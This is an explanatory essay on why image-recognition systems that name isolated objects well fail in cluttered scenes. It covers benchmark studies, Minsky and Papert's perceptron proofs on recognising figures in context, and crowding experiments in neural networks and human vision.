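# Recognition in context: why a pattern learned in isolation may be missed in a complex scene

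## What is the difference between recognising a pattern alone and in a scene?

Object recognition means naming what an image shows. Computer programs learn to do this from labelled pictures, and the best ones name everyday objects very accurately when a single object fills the frame. These same programs make more mistakes when the object is among other things, partly hidden, or in an unusual place. Psychologists were studying a version of this difficulty in people in the 1920s. In computer vision, it affects how reliably a good test score predicts how well a program will handle ordinary, unselected pictures.

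Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, tested six recognition programs on photographs that people had taken of objects in their own homes. Each program received the whole photograph, and then only the part inside a box drawn around the object. Accuracy on bananas was 26.88% with the whole photograph and 70.3% with the box. Most objects gained less than bananas did, but across all six programs the box raised accuracy by around 20 to 30 percentage points. Removing the surroundings probably explains only part of that gain, because programs of this type rescale every input to one fixed size, so cropping to the box also enlarges the object.

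The target is the object that the program has to name. Isolated recognition means recognising the target when it is whole and alone on a plain or usual background. Recognition in context means recognising the same target in a scene with other structure.

Recognising a banana alone and recognising it in a scene feel much alike to a person, since the banana has not changed. Training a program on examples doesn't give it a definition of a banana. It sets millions of internal numbers so that pictures resembling the examples produce the right label, and the labels do not mark which pixels belonged to the fruit. When the same banana is on a crowded table, most of the input is new. Even a small change can make such a program fail. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), a network trained on images with one kind of random speckle did no better than guessing on images with another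 kind, although people hardly notice the difference. Programs have since become better at handling unfamiliar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that models had very probably never met, and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

### How the programs work

The program learns from a training set, a collection of images that people have labelled. It produces a label for an image, and a procedure then slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the score of the right label. After many rounds, researchers measure its accuracy on a test set of images not used in training. The two sets usually come from the same source. Much research has taken both from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

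A classifier gives the whole image one score per class, and the class with the highest score counts as its answer. A detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label, so it has to find objects as well as name them. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), the source of Borji's household photographs, calls the programs it tested "object detectors", although they were classifiers. Borji objects to this with good reason. A classifier that receives a photograph of a banana next to a mug gets no hint about which one the tester has in mind. If the tester means the banana and the classifier answers "mug", the tester records an error.

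Many classifiers are convolutional networks. The first layer slides a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, across the image. At every position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern, such as an edge from dark to light, resembles the grid. The next layer does the same to the resulting map of responses, so each of its own responses depends on a larger patch of the image. After many layers, each response depends on most of the image.

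At some stage, the network also merges the responses at many positions into one value by taking their average or maximum, a step called pooling. If a grid responds with 0.9 at one position and 0 at eight others, the maximum is 0.9 and the average is 0.1. Neither value shows where the response arose or which object caused it.

Transformers instead cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A step called attention then compares every patch with every other and uses each comparison to set how much weight one patch gives to information from the other. It replaces each patch's list with a weighted average of information from all the patches. Even in the first layer, a patch of wallpaper in the far corner can therefore affect the numbers for the banana.

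A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Typically, it converts the image into lists of numbers, places them alongside the words of a question, and produces the answer piece by piece. The tester can ask about "the object to the left of the mug", so it is clear which object is meant, whereas this can be ambiguous with a plain classifier.

### What a scene changes

Clutter is all the structure in a scene other than the target. In its pure form, it adds to the image without changing the target. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), for example, the target is a handwritten digit that stays the same while other objects appear beside it or a photograph of a place fills the space around it.

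Occlusion removes information by hiding part of the target behind something else. The type of cover may also matter, so *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) compares several, including plain black and another object.

The background can change even when the target is fully visible and has no other objects near it. Photographs of sea lions mostly contain water, so a classifier can raise its training score by treating water as evidence for "sea lion". In a photograph of a sea lion in a car park, that evidence is missing, and the background may instead be evidence for another class.

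An ordinary photograph can combine all of these difficulties with unusual lighting, an odd angle and a small target. Experimenters vary them separately because an error on such a photograph could have any of several causes, and the remedies differ. For example, a method for completing hidden outlines will not help a classifier that relies on water in the background.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, show how much this separation can recover. They cut the labelled objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with an image-editing program. They then pasted each object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or that of a different image. One model they tested, a transformer trained first to match images with captions and then further trained on ImageNet, named 81.92% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly.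 Its accuracy on the edited photographs, in per cent, was as follows.

| Pasted object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44.78 | 39.37 | 7.15 | 5.57 |
| 9/64 | 63.65 | 58.83 | 28.56 | 25.46 |
| 1/4 | 71.31 | 70.46 | 46.43 | 47.93 |

When the largest object is in the centre, a foreign background lowers accuracy by about 25 points, while moving the object to the corner of its own background lowers it by less than one. For the smallest object, a foreign background lowers accuracy by almost 38 points, so size and background compound each other. Comparing only the ordinary photographs with the lowest-scoring condition would have shown a fall from 82% to under 6%, but not how much of it was due to size, position or surroundings. Fatima and colleagues pasted rectangles rather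 than exact outlines, so a strip of the old background came along with each object, and the visible seam may account for some of the loss.

### The context gap

The size of the difference between the two tasks has a simple measure:

context gap = A(alone) − A(scene)

Here A(alone) is the percentage of targets a system names correctly in isolation, and A(scene) is the percentage of the same targets it names correctly in scenes. A system that names 90 of 100 targets correctly in isolation and 60 in scenes has a context gap of 30 points. For Borji's bananas the gap is about 43 points, though the reservation about enlargement applies.

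The targets shown alone and in scenes have to be the same. If the scenes contained harder objects, the formula would give a positive gap even for a system that scenes did not affect, which is why the paired test presents every target both ways. The gap is also a net figure. With a hundred targets, a gap of thirty points may mean that the system missed thirty in scenes that it recognised alone, or that it missed thirty-five and recognised five others only in scenes.

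An object can be easier to recognise in a scene than alone, because its surroundings carry information. According to *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image, does worse on a tightly cropped object than on one with some background left around it. When Fatima and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet photographs, a classifier still often gave the missing object's label for some classes, such as snorkel, gondola and volleyball. A correct label in a scene is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, and a system that does nearly as well in scenes as on isolated objects, or better, may be relying on the background.

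A large gap between recognition alone and in a scene counts as a failure only if the image still contains enough information to identify the target. If a cushion covers all but the tip of a banana, nobody can name it, so the error comes from the picture rather than the system. The usual way to check is to show people the same images.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, uses reviewers who get the same image and question as the models but have not seen any model's answers. Its makers simplify, rewrite or drop any item that needs unusually long inspection, with 60 seconds as the limit. When the reviewers disagree, the makers ask whether the wording was ambiguous, several answers were plausible, the image was unclear, or somebody made a mistake. Of these causes, only an unclear image means that the target could not be identified.

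The human accuracy figure must also come from a comparable task. Barbu and colleagues report that people are about 95% accurate on their household photographs, but this preliminary result came from seven annotators who said which objects were present in the scene, whereas the classifiers had to give one particular label. The 2026 occlusion experiment is closer to a fair comparison because it tested 165 people on the same partly hidden objects as the models. People were right 87.10% of the time when another object hid part of the one they were judging. However, they only had to answer "same" or "different", so guessing would be right about half the time if both answers were equally common.

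Human accuracy shows that the distorted images still contain information about the object, but not how much. Li and colleagues gave 19 people 2.5 seconds to view each distorted image and collected 11,400 answers. The best model did far better than the best person on images overlaid with geometric shapes or with stickers cut from other pictures, both of which hide parts of the target. But current models as a group scored low on the distorted images, so the distortions might have destroyed the information needed to name the object. As a second check, the researchers retrained one model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 64.4% to 89.8% on shapes, so the images held more usable information than the model had first extracted. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model used cues that people do not use. If so, the second check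 measures what a program can learn to predict from the pixels, which is a looser standard than being able to see the object.

People can also miss a familiar shape in plain view when it is part of a larger drawing. In 1926 the psychologist Kurt Gottschaldt showed simple line figures to one group three times and to another 520 times, then hid the figures in larger drawings. Fewer than 10% of either group suspected anything, and only about 30% found the figure when told to search (Behrens, 2000, *Revisiting Gottschaldt*). *Effects of practice and transfer in the detection of embedded figures* (2004) reports clear benefits from practice, which qualifies the idea that experience doesn't help. The basic effect is still reasonably well supported. In *Developing the Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)* (2017), de-Wit, Huygelier and colleagues tested 255 students and found that a shape becomes harder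 to pick out as more of its lines continue into the surrounding pattern.

### Why ordinary test scores do not reveal the gap

The large image collections consist of photographs that people took on purpose and very often wanted to share. Barbu and colleagues point out that such photographs are less likely to show odd angles, poor light, hidden parts or unusual settings. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle. Vision researchers call this "photographer bias", a term that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) borrows from the study of human gaze, and *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) finds it in four standard collections. The centring is clearest in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, where every image has an empty black margin.

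Fatima and colleagues measured how far the centre of each object's bounding box in ImageNet lies from the centre of the image, and what fraction of the image the box covers. In most classes, the objects were strongly centred and covered about half the image on average. The usual preprocessing exaggerates this tendency because it shrinks each image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224-pixel square.

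Position probably does less to make ImageNet images easy than the object's size and the lack of competitors. When *ImageNet-Hard* centred crops on nine points of each image, the worst point lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points on ImageNet, against roughly 25 on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and 23 on ObjectNet. The drop on ImageNet is probably small because an object that fills half the frame stays visible wherever the crop is centred. A high ImageNet score mostly estimates A(alone) and leaves A(scene) unknown, so two classifiers with the same score may have very different gaps.

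For ObjectNet, an attempt at a better test, Barbu and colleagues had thousands of people photograph household objects in randomly assigned rooms, rotations and viewpoints. Classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. It is still used as a standard test of robustness, for instance in *Perception Encoder* (2025). But the drop in accuracy is not a context gap, because the two collections contain different objects, and a chair lying on its back is hard to recognise in an empty room as well. Nobody controlled the clutter either. Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, while Borji finds the images more cluttered than ImageNet's. Both may be right, since ImageNet's images are so tidy. A new model can therefore improve its ObjectNet score by getting better at recognising overturned chairs, without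 narrowing its context gap.

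## Can it be proved that a scene makes a pattern harder to recognise?

Measurements such as Borji's apply only to the programs he tested, and a better program might not have the same gap. A proof can cover every machine of a given type, however well it is trained. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, gave such proofs for a simple type of machine called the perceptron. Their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, has a section on recognising figures in context. In one example, the figure is a full row of black squares on a grid. A perceptron can recognise the row alone by checking squares two at a time, but to find it among other black squares, it must check more squares at a time as the grid gets larger.

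### A weighted vote of small tests

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the 1950s as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Minsky and Papert studied an idealised version of it. The picture is a grid of squares, also called points, each of them black or white, and X stands for the set of black squares. The machine has to answer a yes-or-no question about X, which mathematicians call a predicate, such as "is X a circle?". It runs many small tests on the picture, and each test φ gives 1 for yes or 0 for no. The machine multiplies every result by a fixed weight α, which may be negative, and adds up the products. It accepts the picture, meaning that it answers yes, if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

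α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + α₃φ₃(X) + … > θ

Without some limit on the tests, this definition excludes nothing. Suppes and Rottmayer point out that a single complicated test could then compute the answer by itself, and the sum would merely pass on its result. Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, therefore restrict the tests, mainly in two ways. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each test covers only a small region of the picture. In an order-limited perceptron, a test may combine squares from anywhere in the picture, but no more than k of them. The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which some choice of tests, weights and threshold gives the right answer on every picture.

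Some properties that seem to concern a whole figure have a low order. One example is convexity. A solid figure is convex if it has no dents or holes. The machine can check this with one test for every pair of squares. Each test gives 1 if both squares are black and the square midway between them is white, and the figure is convex if all the tests give 0. Each test depends on three squares, so the order is at most 3, however large the figure is.

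### A single black point

The simplest target is one black square on a white grid. Minsky and Papert proved that no diameter-limited perceptron can accept every picture with exactly one black square and reject all others. Suppose that such a machine exists, and let f be its total on a picture.

1. The machine has to reject the blank picture, so f(blank) ≤ θ.
2. It has to accept a picture whose only black point is p, so f(p) > θ. Adding p to the blank picture therefore raises the total by a positive amount, f(p) − f(blank).
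3. Choose another point q, so far from p that no test covers both. The machine has to accept q alone as well, so f(q) > θ.
4. Now add p to the picture that already contains q. Only the tests that cover p can change their results. None of them reaches q, so they change exactly as they did in step 2, and the total rises by the same amount.

The total for the picture with both points is therefore f(q) + f(p) − f(blank), which is above θ, so the machine wrongly accepts it. For example, if the threshold θ is 5 and the totals are 3 for the blank picture, 6 for p and 7 for q, the total for the picture with both points is 10. Training cannot fix this, because the argument holds for all weights.

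To rule out a second black square, the machine needs a test that depends on both squares at once. If tests may combine distant squares, pairs are enough. Suppose each black square adds 1 to the total, each pair of black squares subtracts 2, and the machine accepts any total above 0. One black square scores 1, two score 2 − 2 = 0, and three score 3 − 6 = −3. The order is therefore 2, since the proof above covers tests on very small regions and so rules out tests on single squares.

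In this example the second point is the clutter, and it makes the machine accept a picture it should reject. But the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Does the picture contain a black point?" has order 1, since the machine can count the black squares and accept any total above 0. Finding a single point in a scene is therefore easier than checking that it is alone.

### A full row, alone and in company

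The opposite can be true for larger targets. Section 6.6 of the book uses a horizontal line that crosses the whole picture. The theorems of the 1967 paper are enough to reconstruct the result, although the book may prove it differently.

Take a grid that is n squares wide. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the numbers of black squares in the first row, the second row and so on, and let |X| be the number of black squares in the whole picture. The following score identifies a picture that consists of exactly one full row, with every other square white:

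score = c₁(c₁ − n) + c₂(c₂ − n) + … − (|X| − n)²

The machine accepts if the score exceeds −1. Each product is 0 if its row is empty or full, and negative otherwise. The last term is 0 if the picture has exactly n black squares, and otherwise it lowers the score. The score is therefore 0 only if one row is full and the rest are empty. Any other picture scores −1 or less, because the score is always a whole number.

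On a three-by-three grid, a full row alone scores 0. If one stray black square appears in the second row, that row contributes 1 × (1 − 3) = −2, and the last term contributes −(4 − 3)² = −1. The score is then −3, so the machine rejects the picture.

Multiplying out the score shows that the machine only has to test squares singly or in pairs. Each black square adds n to the total, each pair of black squares in different rows subtracts 2, and the machine accepts if the total exceeds n² − 1. On the small grid the threshold is 8. The full row totals 9, so the machine accepts it. Adding a stray square lowers the total to 12 − 6 = 6, which is too low. The same rule works for a grid of any size, so the order is at most 2.

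A low order does not make this a practical design. On a grid 400 squares wide, a full row totals 160,000 and a row with one square missing totals 159,600, a difference of 0.25 per cent. Minsky and Papert warn that thresholds this sharp cause trouble if there is any noise, and that a slight change in the definition of a pattern can make it unrecognisable.

This machine has a context gap of 100 points, the largest possible. It accepts every full row on a white background and rejects every picture that contains anything besides the row. But so far this shows only that its weights suit a different task from detecting whether a picture contains a full row. Another set of weights might be able to do that.

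Two pictures are enough to prove that, on a grid with three rows of four squares, no weighting of the tests can recognise the pattern in a scene if each test depends on at most two squares.

| Black squares in the three rows | Black squares in total | Pairs in the same row | Pairs in different rows | Contains a full row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | No |

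Rearranging the squares within a row, or swapping whole rows, does not change whether a picture contains a full row. Suppose a machine with tests on pairs always answered correctly. Adding up its totals over all these rearrangements would give another correct machine. In the new machine, all single squares would have one weight, all pairs in the same row another, and all pairs in different rows a third. Its total would therefore depend only on the three counts in the middle of the table. These counts are equal for the two pictures, so the machine would give both the same answer and get one wrong.

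The counts come from Minsky and Papert, who used them for a related problem about connected figures. They add that tests on pairs are still enough if the rows have only three squares, so the difficulty depends on the size of the grid. The second picture also suggests a cause. It has two rows that each lack one square, and by these counts they provide as much evidence as one complete row with two stray squares.

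### The one-in-a-box theorem

Tests on three or four squares can tell these two pictures apart, but they run into the same problem on larger grids. The general proof starts from the fact that a picture contains no full row exactly when every row has at least one white square. Swapping yes and no only reverses the signs of the weights, so the order stays the same. Swapping black and white also keeps the order the same, because each test still depends on the same squares. "Contains a full row" therefore has the same order as "has at least one black square in every row".

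Minsky and Papert's one-in-a-box theorem gives that order. The squares of a picture are divided into m separate boxes of 4m² squares each. The predicate is true when every box contains at least one black square, and its order is at least m. The proof starts by assuming that a machine gives the right answer on every picture and that each of its tests depends on at most K squares.

1. Rewrite every test as a combination of masks. A mask is a test that gives 1 if all the squares in some fixed set are black. "This square is black and that one is white", for example, is the mask for the first square minus the mask for both. No mask in the combination needs more squares than the original test did.
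2. Add up the machine's totals over all rearrangements of the squares within each box. The right answer does not change when squares move about inside their box, so this produces another correct machine. In it, the weight of a mask depends only on how many squares the mask has in each box.
3. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₘ be the numbers of black squares in the boxes. The number of masks of each kind that give 1 is a polynomial in these counts. A box with x black squares, for instance, satisfies x(x − 1)/2 of the masks that have two squares in that box. Subtracting the threshold from the machine's total therefore gives a polynomial Q of degree at most K. It is positive if every count is at least 1, and zero or negative if any count is 0.
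4. Replace all the counts by expressions in a single variable t, setting x₁ = (t − 1)², x₂ = (t − 3)², x₃ = (t − 5)² and so on. The squaring doubles the degree, so Q becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most 2K.
5. Let t take the values 0, 1, 2, …, 2m. At every odd value exactly one box is empty, so Q has to be zero or negative. At every even value no box is empty, so Q has to be positive. Q goes back and forth 2m times, and a polynomial of degree 2K can do this at most 2K times. K is therefore at least m.

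With two boxes, the values 0 to 4 of t give the counts (1, 9), (0, 4), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (9, 1). The right answers are yes, no, yes, no and yes. These alternating answers require a polynomial of degree 4 in t, and so tests on at least two squares. The boxes have to be large because the substitution puts up to (2m − 1)² black squares into one of them.

For the row, this means that a grid of m rows, each 4m² squares wide, requires at least one test that covers m or more squares, so no fixed k is enough for all grids. Tests on m squares are enough if the machine has one for every way of picking one square from each row. Each test gives 1 if all its squares are white, and the machine answers "no full row" if any test gives 1. For 10 rows of 400 squares, that would take about 10²⁶ tests. Recognising the row alone on the same grid takes 4,000 tests on single squares and 7.2 million on pairs.

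The predicate "contains a full row" is hard, although it only joins easy statements, such as "the third row is full", with "or". Each of those statements has order 1. Minsky and Papert prove a similar result for "and", using a picture split into three parts of equal size, A, B and C. "A has more black squares than C" and "B has more black squares than C" each have order 1, but no fixed order is enough for both statements together as the picture grows.

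The book's other example of a figure in context is a hollow square. According to the 1967 paper, recognising a hollow square alone has order 3, although checking that the sides are equal might seem to require four grid squares at a time. Recognising one in context again has no bounded order, according to the book. The argument for rows carries over. If m square outlines, each made of at least 4m² grid squares, are placed well apart on a large grid and everything else is kept white, the picture contains a complete hollow square unless every outline has a gap. Deciding whether every outline has a gap is the one-in-a-box problem again.

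The same reasoning works for many other shapes, provided that they are large and that pieces of separate copies cannot join to form a complete one. Size matters because a target made of 20 squares never needs an order above 20, since the machine can have one mask for each possible position of the target and accept if any mask gives 1. In the extreme case of a single point, no partial copy can appear as a near miss. The book concludes that recognising figures in context is generally out of reach for perceptrons of bounded order. That is fair for large figures, but its two examples do not show that every scene makes every target harder to recognise.

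### How far the result reaches

A machine with one more layer avoids the problem. Each row has its own detector, which counts the black squares in that row and outputs 1 if there are more than n − 1. A final unit adds up the detectors' outputs and outputs yes if the sum exceeds 0. The grid of 10 rows needs only ten detectors, compared with the 10²⁶ tests above. This machine would now be called a neural network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between the image and the answer.

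Each detector is simply a weighted sum of single squares. The only reason an order-limited perceptron cannot use one as a test is that it depends on 400 squares. Order measures how many squares a test depends on, not how complicated the test is. By that measure, checking whether 400 squares are all black is much harder than any question about three squares, although a computer can do it by counting. A program that reads the grid one row at a time could find a full row while storing little more than its position and a count. Minsky and Papert make the same comparison between perceptrons and step-by-step programs for connected figures, where the program has to keep track of only two positions in the picture.

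Minsky and Papert also knew about two-layer machines, which their 1967 paper calls Gamba machines, after A. Gamba, who had built several. The paper gives a general formula for them, with one detector for every figure that the machine should recognise. The formula has no penalty for additional black squares, so the machine accepts any picture that contains one of the figures, as recognition in context requires. Minsky and Papert nevertheless felt "quite certain" that these machines could not recognise deeper geometric properties, because most such properties would need far too many detectors. They offered no proof, and admitted that they did not understand the machines very well.

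Detecting a pattern wherever it appears can take many detectors. A full row can appear in only as many places as there are rows, but a banana can appear anywhere in a photograph, at many sizes and angles. Convolutional networks need fewer separate detectors because they reuse each one at every position. Maximum pooling then acts as the "or" that a single vote of small tests cannot compute. Average pooling lets weak responses from the rest of the scene add up again, so it can still cause interference in deep networks. Most classifiers also end with a weighted sum, but the proof does not apply to that sum because each quantity in it can depend on the whole image.

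An early critic, H. D. Block, admired the book's mathematics but thought its title would mislead readers who wanted to know about perceptrons in general. In the part of his review that *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) reproduces, he complains that Minsky and Papert use "perceptron" for a restricted subset of the machines the word had covered. His complaint about the name is reasonable, but some restriction was unavoidable, since nobody can prove a limit on machines whose tests may do anything. The objection matters most for readers who apply the theorems to machines with more layers.

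Even for single-layer machines, the theorem concerns perfect accuracy on every possible picture. A machine that breaks the limit must be wrong on at least one picture, but the proof does not establish how often. Suppose that every square on the grid of 10 rows is black or white at random. A machine that always answers "no full row" would miss every full row, yet it would be wrong less than once in 10¹¹⁹ pictures. A high order therefore does not predict a low score on a test set, because a machine can score well without being able to find the target.

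The range of pictures a machine must handle can also change how hard a question is. One example is whether a figure is connected, meaning in one piece. Minsky and Papert use an argument like the one for a single point to show that no diameter-limited perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected. The one-in-a-box theorem extends this result to order-limited perceptrons. If every other row of a grid is filled, the figure is connected only if each row in between has at least one black square to join the filled rows on either side.

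But Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, points out a less familiar result that at first surprised Minsky and Papert. A perceptron can detect whether a figure is connected if the pictures are certain to have no holes. The number of black squares, minus the number of pairs of black squares that share an edge, plus the number of two-by-two black blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Without holes, this is the number of pieces, and no test has to cover more than a two-by-two block.

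Showing a target alone similarly narrows the range of pictures, so a system can use a simple rule that works for all of them but fails once other things may appear. For connectedness, the theory can be used to identify exactly which addition to the pictures causes the failure. It can't be used as precisely for photographs, because nobody can write down the predicate "contains a banana".

By the 1980s researchers were training networks with hidden layers, and research on neural networks revived under the name of connectionism. Papert (1988) remarked that the subject had moved from technical journals to the *New York Times Book Review*, which presented it as a counter-revolution in the study of the mind. In his foreword to a later edition of *Perceptrons*, Léon Bottou (2017) suggests that Minsky and Papert understood something that was missing from the neural network research of the 1960s and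 1980s and is probably missing from deep learning too. He may be right, but the theorem about rows is not evidence for this, because adding one hidden layer fully overcomes the limit it describes for the full row.

The theorem concerns whether suitable weights exist, but even if they do, a network may fail to learn them. In the book's introduction, Minsky and Papert argue that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". The row detectors have such structure, because somebody who knew that rows mattered connected each detector to one row. A network that learns from examples has to learn that rows matter, and pictures of isolated rows do little to teach it this. If none of the other training pictures has exactly n black squares, the network can classify every training picture correctly by counting black squares and accepting n. That rule fails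 when a stray square appears beside the row.

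## What happens when other objects stand close to the target?

A network trained on pictures of single digits can fail to recognise a digit when another character appears beside it, even though every pixel of the digit is still there. Vision researchers call the neighbouring object a flanker. Crowding is the loss of recognition that flankers cause when they stand close to the target without covering it. The term comes from research on human vision, since people also have this difficulty, mostly with things they are not looking at directly.

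### Digits with neighbours

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained small networks to name the even handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so guessing would be right about one time in five. Each training image was a square 1,920 pixels wide, with a single digit in a 120-pixel square somewhere along the horizontal midline. For the tests, they added flankers of the same size: either one on the side nearer the centre of the image, one on the outer side, or the same character on both sides. The flankers were odd handwritten digits, handwritten characters from Omniglot, or printed letters in many typefaces from notMNIST.

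The standard network had three rounds of convolution and maximum pooling, followed by a weighted sum. Its accuracy fell when a flanker appeared, and a second flanker did as much harm or more. Accuracy recovered as the flankers moved away from the target. The position of the whole group in the image made no difference, as expected of a network that applies the same grids of weights everywhere. Volokitin and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves and give no percentages, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

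They also report that flankers do more harm the more they resemble the target. Accuracy fell more with even digits as flankers than with odd digits, and slightly less with Omniglot characters than with odd digits. But printed letters did much more harm than odd digits or Omniglot characters, although they look less like handwritten digits. About 40% of the printed letters' pixels are white, compared with about 20% for the handwritten characters, and they have more edges for the network to respond to. The number of white pixels and edges in a flanker therefore seems to matter at least as much as its resemblance to the target.

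The result for even digits may reflect ambiguity about which digit is the target, as with the banana and the mug, rather than crowding. The network was trained to label even digits, and in this test it pooled over the whole image before its final layer, discarding position. If a 4 stands between two 8s, the network has no way to identify the 4 as the target.

The program shrinks each image to 60 pixels across before the standard network receives it, which leaves the digit less than four pixels wide. The grids in the first layer are five pixels wide, so some of these grids cover parts of both the digit and a flanker directly beside it. Volokitin and colleagues attribute the effect of distance mainly to pooling, but at this resolution the digit and the flanker probably start to mix before any pooling.

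### A network with a sharp centre

The other network in the study imitates the retina, which registers fine detail only near the point of gaze. It receives eleven square crops of the image, all with the same centre. The smallest is 60 pixels wide, the largest covers the whole image, and each is about 1.4 times as wide as the one before. The program resizes them all to 60 pixels wide, so the smaller crops show the centre in detail and the larger ones show more of the scene in less detail. The network applies the same weights to every crop and at some layer takes the maximum across the crops.

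After training on isolated digits, this network still recognised a digit between flankers if the digit was near the centre of the image. Further out it failed, and a single flanker on the side towards the centre impaired recognition as much as two did. It was also the only network that could recognise digits placed on photographs of places, again only near the centre. This ability depended on leaving out contrast normalisation, a step that dims the small crops so that they do not dominate the maximum. With that step included, accuracy was the same at every position, and the network failed on the photographs, as the standard one did.

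Volokitin and colleagues conclude that the network is robust to clutter as long as it can aim at the right part of the image. The stated sizes suggest why. If the digit is centred and the flankers touch its square, the three smallest crops contain no part of the flankers. In the third crop, the digit also fills the frame, making it sixteen times as wide as in the standard network's input. The network thus gets roughly the same help as a classifier that receives only the box around Borji's banana, and something else must find the target first.

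Combining the network's crops straight after the first layer also led to more crowding than combining them at the last. The paper's summary states more broadly that pooling in early layers increases crowding, but this evidence concerns pooling across crops. A standard network that kept most of its positions until the end did worse on isolated digits than those that pooled completely across positions, probably because such pooling helps a network to recognise a digit wherever it appears.

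### Training with flankers

One possible remedy is to put flankers in the training pictures. Volokitin and colleagues trained both kinds of network on digits with the same odd digit 120 pixels away on each side. The networks then recognised digits with flankers at that distance better than digits alone, so their context gap was negative. But when the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits.

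In a further experiment, the flankers' distance from the target varied during training and was set separately for each side at 120, 240 or 480 pixels. The networks then recognised the target reliably with flankers at 360 pixels, a distance not used in training. But the standard network failed again when there were two flankers on each side instead of one. Only the network with the sharp centre and no contrast normalisation still recognised the target, and only when the target was in the centre.

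Volokitin and colleagues infer that a network would need training on every possible arrangement of flankers, which is not feasible. Their results suggest that "every" is too strong, since the networks handled a new distance between two familiar ones. However, the networks had trouble when there were more flankers than in any training image. Objects in real scenes vary in number, distance, shape and size at once, so training on enough arrangements remains a practical concern.

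*Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* exists in two versions that describe this result differently. The summary of the first, a memo from June 2017, states that training with flankers "does not improve performance with crowding". The conference version claims only that such training does not make networks robust to arrangements they have not seen. The later wording is the accurate one, because even the memo reports that training helped when the flankers were arranged as they had been in training. The experiment with varied distances appears only in the conference version.

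### Crowding in people

A reader can experience crowding by looking at one word on a page and trying to read another a few centimetres away without moving the eyes. The letters run together, though each would be legible there on its own. In experiments, people look at a mark in the centre of a screen while the target and its flankers appear to one side, too briefly for people to look over at them.

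How close flankers must be to interfere depends on the target's eccentricity, its distance from the point of gaze. Flankers normally interfere only if their centres are within half that distance of the target's centre. This is Bouma's rule, named after the vision researcher Herman Bouma, who in 1970 published experiments on recognising letters away from the point of gaze. Suppose someone sits 57 cm from a screen, where one centimetre takes up about one degree of the visual field, and looks at a point 10 cm to the left of a letter. Other letters then interfere if they are less than about 5 cm from it. If the person's gaze moves to 4 cm from the letter, the limit shrinks to about 2 cm. A neighbour 3 cm from the letter therefore interferes before the gaze moves but not afterwards, although the screen has not changed.

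The factor of one half is only a typical value. In *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance*, Kurzawski, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured 50 people and report that the distance varies twofold among healthy adults. A twofold spread around 5 cm would run from about 3.5 to 7 cm. They link the distance to the size of V4, one of the brain's maps of the visual field.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, also note that the size of the letters hardly matters, because small ones crowd each other over the same distance as large ones. They add that similarity matters a good deal, so black letters interfere with a black letter more than white ones do. Skoczek, Acton and colleagues (2025), in *Target-flanker similarity alters the spatial profile of visual crowding*, asked people which way the gap in a small ring faced while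 two similar rings, the flankers, stood beside it. They modelled the wrong answers as a weighted mixture of the target's direction and the flankers', with weights that changed as the rings moved closer together. On this account, people still take in the target's features but combine them with those of the flankers.

Crowding usually stops when the viewer looks straight at the target. One current theory attributes this to feedback, the signals that the brain sends back to earlier stages of vision to check a first interpretation. According to the theory, this checking works mainly in the centre of the visual field. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) uses the theory to predict that crowding should also appear at the centre if another image replaces the target quickly enough to make the check ineffective. The paper's model covers a different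 illusion, so the claim about crowding is still a prediction.

### Do networks crowd in the same way?

Lonnqvist and colleagues tested convolutional networks with a method close to that of the human experiments. They trained the networks on eight letters, each shown alone on a grey image 224 pixels wide. The letter was 56 pixels from the centre, on the left for most of the networks and on the right for the others. The networks also learned two classes of photographs, ruins and neighbourhoods. Flankers appeared only in the tests, 25 to 45 pixels from the letter. If the centre of the image is treated as the point of gaze, Bouma's rule predicts that flankers interfere only within about 28 pixels of the letter, so most of these flankers would not impair a person's recognition of it.

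Nearby objects, or flankers, greatly reduced the accuracy of the simplest network, a five-layer variant of AlexNet, which popularized deep networks for image recognition in 2012. It identified 97% of the letters correctly when they appeared alone and at most 35% with one flanker, a context gap of at least 62 points. Moving the flanker farther away hardly helped. By extrapolation, it would have had to be 218 pixels away, almost the width of the image, to have no effect.

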